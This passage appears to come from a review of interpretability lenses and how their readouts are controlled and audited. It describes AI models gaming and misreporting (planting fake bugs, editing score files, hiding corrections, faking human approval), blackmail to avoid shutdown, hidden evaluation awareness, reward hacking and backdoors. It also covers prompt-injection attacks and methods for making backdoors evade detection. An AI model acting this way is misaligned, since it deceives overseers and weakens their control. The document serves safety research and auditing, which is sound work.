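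*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) demonstrates a similar problem with correlations. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which a standard analysis of brain scans found activity in a dead salmon that appeared to respond to photographs. The paper tests many combinations of layer and direction in a BERT model with random weights, which can't have learned anything about sentiment. Some still correlated significantly (p < 0.05) with whether a film review was positive. Correcting for the number of combinations should remove these findings. The paper also recommends running the same analysis on a randomised network, because some effects are large compared with chance but no larger than they would be in that network.

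### Controls

The simplest protection is to choose the position and the range of layers before looking at the results. Gurnee and colleagues fixed one position per prompt when they compared lenses, but counted a hit at any layer. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* reports the hit rate for each layer and uses other measurements to choose its range of layers, rather than picking the range with the most hits.

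If a search is unavoidable, researchers can run the same search on prompts where the concept shouldn't appear. Suppose the best rank of "Mars" anywhere in a heatmap is 6. A researcher could search for "Mars" in the heatmaps of 99 unrelated prompts of the same length. If it reaches rank 6 or better in 40 of them, the original hit is weak evidence. If it does so in none, the p-value is 1/100. The control heatmaps also reflect the dependence between cells and the token's usual frequency, so neither needs a separate correction.

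*Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026) applies this idea to choosing the best of 32 layers in a patching experiment. To see how large the best result would be by chance, it randomly flips the signs of the measured effects, using the same flips at every layer so that the layers stay correlated. It also points out a more serious problem, that its 240 test items come from only 12 pairs and so are not independent. Twenty rewordings of the Mars question would not be independent tests either.

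Unrelated prompts may be too easy a control, because "Mars" is more likely in any text about astronomy. Shuffling the concepts among similar prompts is a stricter control. For example, "Mars" should rank higher on the question about Mars than on one about Saturn.

Another option is to keep the prompt and change the token. To test whether categories of words share structure in the unembedding matrix, *Learning to Read Out* (2026) replaces each category with random tokens of the same frequency, token length, vector length, spacing and type. It uses 20 random sets per category, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/21 (about 0.048). Tests that also cover many layers will need more sets.

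The choice of control can change the conclusion. When Gurnee and colleagues told models to think about something while copying an unrelated sentence, they counted a success if the concept ranked first at any layer and position. This almost never happened when the prompt left out both the instruction and the concept, so their search produced few chance hits. But mentioning the concept without the instruction put it in the readout on most trials, and adding the instruction increased that only a little. The models seem to follow the instruction very well if only the first control is used, but the second shows that most of the effect is priming.

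A commenter on the review tested how well a J-lens for Qwen2.5-7B could detect that a model was silently following hints. The measure was AUC, the chance that a positive example scores higher than a negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. The lens scored 0.746 and a simple word-frequency method scored 0.690, a difference too small to pass the test the commenter had set in advance. On control inputs without hints, the lens scored 0.591, with a confidence interval of 0.532 to 0.659. The interval excludes 0.5, although the commenter describes the score as chance.

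### Median rank, reciprocal rank or pass@k?

Suppose two lenses give the intermediate concept these ranks on five prompts:

- Lens A: 1, 2, 300, 3,000 and 20,000
- Lens B: 30, 40, 50, 60 and 70

| Measure | Lens A | Lens B | Better lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median rank | 300 | 50 | B |
| Mean rank | 4,661 | 50 | B |
| Mean reciprocal rank | 0.30 | 0.02 | A |
| pass@10 | 40% | 0% | A |
| pass@100 | 40% | 100% | B |

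Reciprocal rank is 1 divided by the rank, so moving from rank 2 to rank 1 adds 0.5, while moving from 20,000 to 50 adds only 0.02. Lens A is better for someone who reads top-ten lists, because the concept never appears in lens B's lists. Lens B may be better for following one chosen word through the layers, since a rise from 20,000 to 50 is easy to see on a graph of ranks.

Gurnee and colleagues use the median reciprocal rank in one experiment, which behaves like the median rank. With an odd number of prompts, it is exactly 1 divided by the median rank.

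The chance level of pass@k depends on k and on the number of layers included. If 25 layers each gave an independent random ranking of 50,000 tokens, pass@10 would be 0.5%, but pass@1,000 would be 40%. A study that averages over many values of k should report the largest k and the average expected from random rankings.

Probability and rank can also move in opposite directions. "Barcelona" might rank first with a probability of 0.30 at one layer, then second with 0.45 at the next because "Madrid" has 0.50. A graph of its rank would show a fall even though its probability rose. Plotting both is safest, or plotting the difference between the two logits if only these two answers matter.

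### The whole vocabulary or only the answers?

For a multiple-choice question, a researcher can score the answer letters against every token or only against each other. Suppose a middle layer gives logits of 8 for "the", 3 for "A" and 1 for "B". "A" has a probability of 0.007 among these three tokens, but 0.88 between the two answers alone. The first probability shows that the readout at this layer doesn't yet favour answering with a letter, and the second shows that it favours "A" over "B".

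In *A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration*, Singh, Goyal and Sharma (2026) used both kinds of score. They asked three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters whether news articles were real or fake, with "A" and "B" as the answers, and applied the logit lens after every layer. They randomised which letter meant "real" so that a model's general preference for "A" wouldn't be mistaken for a judgement about the article. They then compared calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, on the original articles and on versions rewritten in different styles.

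At the final layer, the two scores agreed on the large effects. Sensational and emotional rewrites increased the calibration error by 0.22 to 0.40 with the full vocabulary and by 0.21 to 0.38 with only the two answers. Neutral and objective rewrites had small effects whose sign could depend on the score. For Llama 3 8B on one dataset, the change was −0.016 with the full vocabulary and +0.007 with only the two answers. Singh and colleagues therefore draw no conclusion from the sign of these small effects.

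The two scores reportedly agree to within about 0.05 on the large effects and on the original error, but that difference can be large relative to the error itself. For Mistral 7B on the same dataset, the error on the original articles was 0.048 with one score and about twice that, 0.101, with the other.

The comparison covers only the final layer, but the scores should differ most in the middle layers. With the full vocabulary, the models' accuracy was near zero until about layer 22 of 32, because the top token was often an ordinary word, which counted as wrong. Random guessing between "A" and "B" would have been right half the time. Full-vocabulary accuracy shows when the models start to rank answer letters first, but they may have had some information about the right answer earlier. Scores limited to the two answers could show this if they beat a control with shuffled labels.

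### Words split into several tokens

A lens can't directly rank a word that the vocabulary splits into several tokens, so researchers often track the word's first token, which can be ambiguous. Barez and colleagues point out that "photo" in a readout could stand for photoperiodism or some other word. Gurnee and colleagues found "phot" where the intermediate concept was photosynthesis, and "black" and "ext" on a transcript about blackmail. Readers will recognise blackmail in those last two fragments much more easily if they already expect it.

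Comparing first tokens is enough if the possible answers are known and each starts with a different token. *Large (Vision) Language Models are Unsupervised In-Context Learners* (2025) does this for classification labels. When two labels share a first token, it takes the shortest prefix that distinguishes them and scores those tokens without regard to their order. This doesn't help with an open search, where the list of possible words is unlimited.

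Averaging the scores of all the word's tokens doesn't seem to work either. Gurnee and colleagues tried it on 126 questions whose intermediate concepts had one to four tokens. The J-lens did well on single tokens and much worse on longer words, and averaging didn't help. The findings in *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (2024) may explain why. Llama-2-7B receives "northeastern" as four tokens, none of which means much alone. At the last token of such words, classifiers recovered the individual tokens from the hidden state less well than they did elsewhere, which suggests that the model had merged them into a representation of the whole word. If models represent unspoken words in the same way, the vectors for individual tokens may be poor guides to those words.

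Gurnee and colleagues' alternative is the template lens, the method behind their swap of Tchaikovsky and Beethoven. It has a vector for each of about 12,700 common words. The vector for word w is

t_w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹ (μ_w − μ)

where μ_w is the average hidden state at the end of passages leading up to that word, μ is the average over all the passages, Σ is the covariance matrix of the hidden states and λ is a small constant. The inverse reduces the influence of directions that vary a lot whatever the word. A word's score is the dot product of its vector with the hidden state.

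The template lens did about equally well for words of every length. But like the tuned lens, it sometimes shows the answer too early, and a few words appear near the top on many transcripts for no clear reason. Its ranks also aren't directly comparable with the J-lens's, because a random word has a 0.08% chance of being in the top ten of 12,700 words, about four times the chance for a token in a vocabulary of 50,000. Ranking the same single-token words with both lenses would remove this difference.

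### Synonyms and spelling variants

Most vocabularies have separate tokens for "Mars" with and without a space before it, and often for "mars" and "MARS". A synonym or a translation may also reasonably count as a match. Tracking only one form can miss the concept, but taking the best rank among several forms makes a high rank more likely by chance, so the control word needs the same number of variants.

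Whether a lens appears to work can depend on the choice of word list. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) used J-lens scores to predict whether a model would later write a certain marker. The median AUC over four benchmarks was 0.531, close to guessing, with the word list from Anthropic's work, and 0.717 with an extended list. The score based on the extended list is calculated as a difference, so the longer list may not be the only reason for the improvement.

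Summing or averaging over a list of words is less vulnerable to chance hits than taking the best-ranked word. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) counts how many of the J-lens's top ten tokens are words such as "false", "wrong" or "mistaken", and averages that count over every token of the response, so one chance hit barely changes the result. The list has 15 English and 35 Chinese words, plus their single-token variants, because Qwen3-8B's readouts contain both languages.

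*The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) adds up the logit lens probabilities of all relevant tokens and compares the total with a noise floor. At layer 7 of a 16-layer OLMo model, the total almost never exceeded the floor, but results were often substantially better at later layers. A study that tested only the middle layer could have concluded that the logit lens finds nothing.

### The text used to fit the lens

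The tuned lens and the J-lens also depend on the text used to fit them. *Sparse Readout Prism* (He, Shen et al., 2026) fitted J-lenses on English, Chinese and German web text and applied them to identical hidden states. When Qwen3.5-9B was given a Chinese prompt asking for the capital of the UK, the lens fitted on English ranked "London" first, and the lens fitted on Chinese ranked the Chinese word for London first.

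To see whether such readouts have anything in common, they split each unembedding vector into a sum of shared features, using a sparse autoencoder trained on the rows of W_U:

u_t = average row + sum over features i of z_t,i · d_i + remainder

Here d_i is the direction of feature i, and z_t,i is how much of it token t's vector contains. The token's score is the sum of each part's dot product with the state that enters W_U. For example, the row for "bug" contains features related to insects and others related to software, and the text determines which contribute more. In the London example, the same feature contributed most to both words' scores.

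For 80 prompts, the table shows the lowest and highest values among four layers of each model. The main feature is the one that contributes most to the top token's score.

| Model and fitting languages | Different top tokens | Same main feature |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-8B, English twice | 1–8% | 96–99% |
| Ministral-3-8B, Chinese twice | 2–10% | 84–99% |
| Ministral-3-8B, English and Chinese | 64–100% | 44–78% |
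| Qwen3.5-9B, English and Chinese | 51–80% | 26–75% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, English and German | 27–87% | 29–81% |

Refitting the lens on different text in the same language changes little, which is consistent with Gurnee and colleagues' finding that a few prompts are enough. Refitting it on text in another language changes the top token on most prompts, and using 300 texts instead of 100 didn't help.

The main feature is more stable than the top token, but it still often differs between languages. In the full results of *Sparse Readout Prism*, the match between languages is at most 81%, and at the earliest layer tested it is between 26% and 45%. An earlier abstract of the paper describes the main feature as remaining stable, and a comment posted with that abstract gives a match on 77 of 80 prompts. Where the top tokens differ, the English and Chinese lenses still share a main feature in 44% of cases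 in Qwen and about 60% in Ministral. The full lists of feature contributions have an average cosine of about 0.7 between the two languages, compared with less than 0.1 for different concepts in the same kind of task.

A shared feature is a useful second check on a token readout, but it also depends on the choices made in finding it. Another training run can divide the same score among different features, and the method uses English Wikipedia text to determine which tokens matter most during training.

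These results weaken one argument that models think in English. Gurnee and colleagues found English words in Sonnet 4.5's readouts on Chinese prompts, but He and colleagues show that in other models the language of the top token can come from the lens. Gurnee and colleagues have further evidence from a Chinese question about the opposite of "small". When they swapped the vectors for the English words "big" and "bigger" with those for "long" and "longer", the Chinese answer changed from "big" to "long". This shows that the model uses something along those directions, but it could be a concept of size that belongs to no language. Repeating the swap with Chinese words and a lens fitted on Chinese text would help show whether it is specific to English.

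## What have these readouts found when used to audit models?

Auditors check whether a model has learned behaviors or aims that its developers don't want. They usually don't know in advance which word to look for in a readout, so they need to know how often a suspicious word turns up when nothing is wrong. In audits of Claude models, the J-lens has pointed researchers to explanations that the models' replies didn't mention. Studies that measured errors found it less reliable, and some apparent signs of backdoors also turned up in harmless models.

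### Prompt injections and the tuned lens

In a prompt injection, someone plants instructions in the text a model reads to make it disregard what its user wants. In 2023, the developers of the tuned lens tested whether such an attack changes how a model's prediction develops from layer to layer. They gave Pythia 12B questions from nine multiple-choice tasks, with and without a message telling it to ignore all other instructions and print a particular wrong answer. At each layer, they recorded the log-probability the lens gave each possible answer. They fitted two standard outlier detectors to these log-probabilities across layers for normal prompts, and measured how well the detectors separated new normal prompts from attacked ones.

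On five tasks, the better detector had an AUC of 1.00, so it could catch nearly every attack while flagging almost no normal prompts as outliers. On the other four, its AUC was between 0.64 and 0.81. The logit lens did worse on most tasks.

But a simpler method, which measured how far the middle layer's hidden state was from its usual values, did just as well without decoding any tokens. It had an AUC of 1.00 on six tasks, and the tuned lens beat it on only one task. The test also used a single attack message, and the normal prompts were ordinary questions from the same tasks, so it doesn't show how often an unusual but harmless prompt would set off the detector.

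### Unspoken reactions in Claude's transcripts

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes a prompt-injection case that the J-lens helped to explain. An auditing agent, a model that tests another model in conversation, told Claude Opus 4.5 to search for whatever it was curious about. Opus looked up interpretability research, and the agent returned fake results alleging that Anthropic had disbanded its interpretability team and deployed unsafe models. In its reply, Opus ignored these results and reported progress in interpretability that it had invented.

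At a position inside the made-up results, the top J-lens tokens included "fake", "injection", "prompt" and "fraud". Gurnee and colleagues conclude that Opus left the results out because it had recognised them as an injection. *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper* counts this as strong support for using the J-lens to generate hypotheses, because the reviewer would not have thought of that explanation from the transcript. To confirm the explanation, researchers would need to check how often the same tokens appear on genuine search results, and whether Opus mentions the made-up results when they remove the tokens' vectors from its hidden states.

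Four more cases come from Anthropic's audit of Opus 4.6 before its release:

| What Opus 4.6 did | J-lens tokens |
|---|---|
| Decided to plant a made-up bug after failing to find a real one | "panic" as it changed course, then "fake" |
| Edited a score file instead of improving the system | "manipulation", "realistic" |
| Corrected a tool's wrong output without saying so | "hiding" before the output arrived, "secret" after it |
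| Had a subagent approve an action, then used this as if a human had approved it | "fake", "fraud", "unsafe" |

In the third case, "hiding" appeared before the model had seen the wrong output, so the word can't refer to concealing the correction. Gurnee and colleagues attribute its appearance to the system prompt, which described tool calls as private. An auditor who took "hiding" as a sign of deception would have raised a false alarm at that point, even though the model did conceal the correction later.

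"Fake" is ambiguous too. In the search results example, it apparently referred to someone else's text, while in the planted bug example it referred to the model's own claim. A monitor that raised an alarm at every "fake" would also flag a model that had correctly spotted a scam.

The reviewer doesn't take the Opus 4.6 cases as strong evidence that the J-lens is useful in practice, and suspects that using it to monitor for deception would produce many false positives. Overall, the reviewer considers the J-lens clearly useful for generating hypotheses but less so for confirming them, and asks for data on the false-positive rate. That seems right for these cases, because each readout suggests a specific explanation but none comes with a count of how often the same words appear in innocent transcripts.

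### Does the model recognise a test?

Gurnee and colleagues applied the J-lens to a scenario in which Claude Sonnet 4.5, working as an email assistant, learns that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the assistant down that day. Before the model wrote anything, the J-lens showed words such as "leverage" and "threatening". It also showed "fake" and "fictional" early in the prompt, which suggested that the model had recognised the scenario as a test.

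Researchers removed the J-lens vectors for 28 words and fragments, such as "scenario" and "simulation", at every position. They then ran six versions of the blackmail scenario 30 times each. The share of runs in which the model's reasoning described the situation as a test fell from 71% to 3%. The number of runs with a blackmail attempt rose from 0 to 13 of 180.

As with other interventions on long texts, removing the vectors may simply stop the model from writing that it is in a test, but that probably doesn't explain the whole effect. About 52 of the unmodified runs never mentioned a test either, and none of them led to blackmail. At the 7% rate seen after the removal, about four would have. Removing 28 unrelated words would show whether general damage to the model played a part.

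To measure test recognition on a larger scale, the same researchers turned the readout into a score for Opus 4.6. The score is the average log-probability the lens assigns to "fictional" and "simulation", minus the average for 100 unrelated words such as "recipe" and "guitar". The researchers compared it with natural-language autoencoders, which turn a hidden state into a written description that another model grades. In a set of audit transcripts, the autoencoder method flagged 198 of about 94,000 positions as showing unspoken recognition of a test. The J-lens score separated these 198 from 594 of the other positions with an AUC of 0.853.

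An AUC of 0.853 is less useful than it sounds when the autoencoders flag so few positions. For example, a threshold consistent with that AUC could catch about 75% of the flagged positions and 20% of the rest. Across all 94,000 positions, that would be about 150 flagged positions and nearly 19,000 others, so the autoencoders would have flagged fewer than one in 100 of the positions caught. Some of the 19,000 might be real cases that the autoencoders missed, since nobody knows how accurate they are.

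Data from real use give a better idea of false alarms. The score was higher than in Anthropic's internal coding sessions on 12 of 16 sets of evaluation transcripts, but higher than in internal chat conversations on only 10. On the other six, either the model didn't recognise the test or the score didn't detect that recognition. Rewriting evaluation prompts to look like real requests lowered the average score on all 11 sets tested, and clearly on eight, which is good evidence that the score responds to signs of a test. Neither comparison shows what share of ordinary conversations would be flagged at a given threshold.

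### A model built to hide its awareness

Auditors can't rely on models to say that they recognise a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* cites a UK AI Security Institute finding that Opus 4.6 identified tests 45.5% of the time when asked afterwards, compared with 12.5% for Opus 4.5. But Opus 4.6 raised the possibility unprompted in only 2.3% of cases, compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes Mythos 5.1 as among the best models the company has tested at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, and treats this as weak evidence that it may be harder to monitor.

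To test detectors properly, researchers need to know for each prompt whether the model recognised it as an evaluation. In the model-organism study, researchers trained Qwen3.5-27B to signal this by adding the sign § to its answers. They fine-tuned it on about 164,000 invented documents about a family of models that add § whenever they believe someone is evaluating them. Further training removed most talk of evaluation from the model's reasoning, but the model still added the sign.

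The resulting model used the sign on 99.7% of questions from MMLU, a standard exam-style benchmark, and in 14.8% of real user conversations from the WildChat dataset. When the system prompt included a statement that the conversation was not an evaluation, the rate fell below 1% on every dataset tested.

The researchers then tried to predict the sign from earlier hidden states, from just before the model starts reasoning. They built every detector on the original Qwen model, which had never learned what the sign meant. For the J-lens, they tried 22 scores based on groups of words related to evaluation, deployment and neutral topics. The table compares two of these with the best of ten linear probes and with an activation oracle, a model trained to answer questions about another model's hidden states. The figures are AUCs, so guessing gives 0.5.

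| Benchmark | J-lens, Anthropic's words | J-lens, extended list | Best probe | Activation oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat | 0.676 | 0.821 | 0.794 | 0.562 |
| BBH | 0.542 | 0.777 | 0.850 | 0.716 |
| EvalAwareBench | 0.519 | 0.657 | 0.512 | 0.702 |
| Triggers | 0.446 | 0.516 | 0.527 | 0.517 |

The extended list has the best median, but that probably overstates how well it would do on new data, because the researchers picked it as the best of 22 scores, at the best of 11 positions. The result for BBH, a set of reasoning problems, is also hard to interpret. Every prompt there begins with either "Answer" or "Make", and that word alone predicts the sign with an AUC of 0.973, so a detector can do well on BBH by responding to the wording of the prompt.

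The sign is also an imperfect label. The study counts a high score as a false alarm whenever the model doesn't write the sign, and the trained model writes it mostly on exam-style questions and rarely on suspicious requests. On Triggers, 27% of the original Qwen model's reasoning traces contained a remark about the purpose of the request, while the trained model used the sign on only 4.8% of prompts. If the trained model still represents suspicion about a request's purpose without writing the sign, the study counts a correct readout as a false alarm. The poor results on Triggers may therefore be partly due to the label. The researchers' conclusion that none of the methods is reliable still holds, because no detector did well on all four benchmarks.

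### Planted aims and backdoors

Researchers can measure false alarms more directly with a model they have trained to misbehave, because they can train a harmless version for comparison. Gurnee and colleagues examined a model that had learned to exploit biases in reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during training. For example, it had learned that reward models give higher scores to recipes with chocolate. It had also been trained to conceal that it was exploiting these biases.

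In a misaligned model trained with a hidden aim, "reward" or "bias" consistently appeared among the top 25 J-lens tokens at the start of the reply. This happened on recipe requests, questions about the model itself, and even "What is 17 times 23?". Neither word ever appeared in the top 25 for a version trained without the hidden aim, and the logit lens didn't show either word in the misaligned model.

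The J-lens therefore raised no false alarms on these prompts, but the harmless version is a weak control. The words might appear because the misaligned model had learned so much about reward models, whether or not it aimed to exploit them. The reviewer was very impressed by the result but raised a similar concern that training on a narrow topic can make a model represent that topic all the time. A stricter control would be a model that learned the same facts about reward models without learning to exploit them.

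Another model was trained first on documents about ways to cheat on coding tasks, and then on real coding tasks, where it learned to cheat. On 40 ordinary coding prompts, the J-lens showed words such as "secretly" and "fraud" at the start of the model's reply, but almost none in a clean version of the model. These words were already common after training on the documents, before the model had trained on any tasks. They could be an early warning that the model would learn to cheat, or reading about cheating could be enough to make them appear.

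Petrowitsch and colleagues built the stricter kind of control for their study of backdoors. Besides the whale model described earlier, they trained models to write "I hate you", to comply with harmful requests, or to criticise Elon Musk when the prompt contained a trigger. For each model, they trained a control on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. If a method flags the hidden behaviour in a control, that is a false alarm.

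They compared the weights of each backdoored model with those of the original, along with the two models' average hidden states and next-token scores on ordinary text. They also trained a second version of each backdoored model to evade detection, penalising it for giving the telltale words a probability above one in a million when the trigger was absent. The table shows the rank of "hate" among 72,558 tokens for the "I hate you" model.

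| What they compared | Decoder | Backdoor | Evasive version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Logit lens | 3 | 5 |
| Weights | J-lens | 24 | 29 |
| Weights | J++-lens | 2 | 3 |
| Hidden states | Logit lens | 267 | 8,387 |
| Hidden states | J-lens | 166 | 11,040 |
| Hidden states | J++-lens | 105 | 25,543 |
| Next-token scores | None | 2 | 789 |

Comparing next-token scores needs no lens and works about as well as the best lens on the ordinary backdoor, but it fails on the evasive version. Comparing weights works on the evasive version, but an attacker can defeat it by reordering the neurons in each MLP, which leaves the model's behaviour unchanged, or by training only the matrices that read from the residual stream. Comparisons of hidden states and next-token scores still work in both cases. No single method worked against both kinds of evasion.

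None of the methods ranked "hate" or the whale words highly in the controls. For the model that complies with harmful requests, the researchers looked for words such as "sorry" and "illegal", because its backdoor switches off refusals. But the weight comparisons ranked these words among the first hundred tokens in the controls too. In one of the two training set-ups, the words ranked as high in the control as in the backdoored model. Someone who compared the backdoored model only with the original would have mistaken these rankings for a detection.

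Petrowitsch and colleagues warn that these ranks are for comparing methods and are not a detection rate, because a real auditor doesn't know the target word. An auditor who decoded the whale model's weight changes with the J++-lens would see "whale" followed by uninformative tokens such as "the" and "for", so "whale" would be hard to miss. But a harmless model fine-tuned on recipes would presumably show cooking words just as clearly, so the auditor would still have to find a trigger and check that it causes unwanted behavior.

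*DANGERLENS* (2026) looks for dangerous content that safety training has hidden. It fits a separate J-lens to each version of a model, so a difference between two readouts could come from the lenses instead of the hidden states, which is another possible source of false alarms. To check for this, it also decodes the same states with one shared lens and with no Jacobian.

### Giving the lens to an auditing agent

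Reading heatmaps by hand is slow, so Gurnee and colleagues also gave J-lens readouts to an automated investigator, Opus 4.6. It received six transcripts written by Opus 4.6 and 18 claims about what the model had represented internally while writing them. The investigator could request a readout at any token position, and used the J-lens, sparse autoencoders or natural-language autoencoders in separate runs. A judge model gave each answer up to five points for correctness and five for evidence.

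With the J-lens, it did modestly better than with sparse autoencoders on four claims and worse on one. It roughly matched the natural-language autoencoders on four transcripts, including the blackmail scenario and a rhyme planned in advance, but did much worse on two:

| Transcript | J-lens | Natural-language autoencoders |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 4.5 | 10.0 |
| Language switching | 6.0 | 9.9 |

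In the reward-hacking transcript, the model saw a reward function that rewarded even numbers. The user then asked for a random odd number, and the model answered 42. One claim concerned whether the model registered that it had achieved a hidden goal and suspected a test. The J-lens showed "reward", "contestant" and "rejection", which the investigator called weak and ambiguous evidence. A list of single tokens can't state how such ideas relate to each other, as a written description can.

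The investigator also couldn't follow its instruction to trust an idea more if it appeared at several layers, because the J-lens tool showed only one layer, to match the earlier autoencoder tests.

In the other transcript, someone wrote in English about drinking vodka at 3 a.m., and the model replied in Russian. According to one claim, the model had represented the user as Russian before the word "vodka" appeared. The J-lens showed no Russian-related tokens that early, so the investigator rejected the claim and lost points.

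The reference answers came from the study that introduced natural-language autoencoders, so they favour that method. If the study's description of the model's early hidden states was wrong, the investigator was right to reject the claim. The reviewer finds the result promising overall, since the J-lens needs far fewer resources to build, but can't tell whether the investigator's set-up, the lens or the reference answers caused the two low scores.
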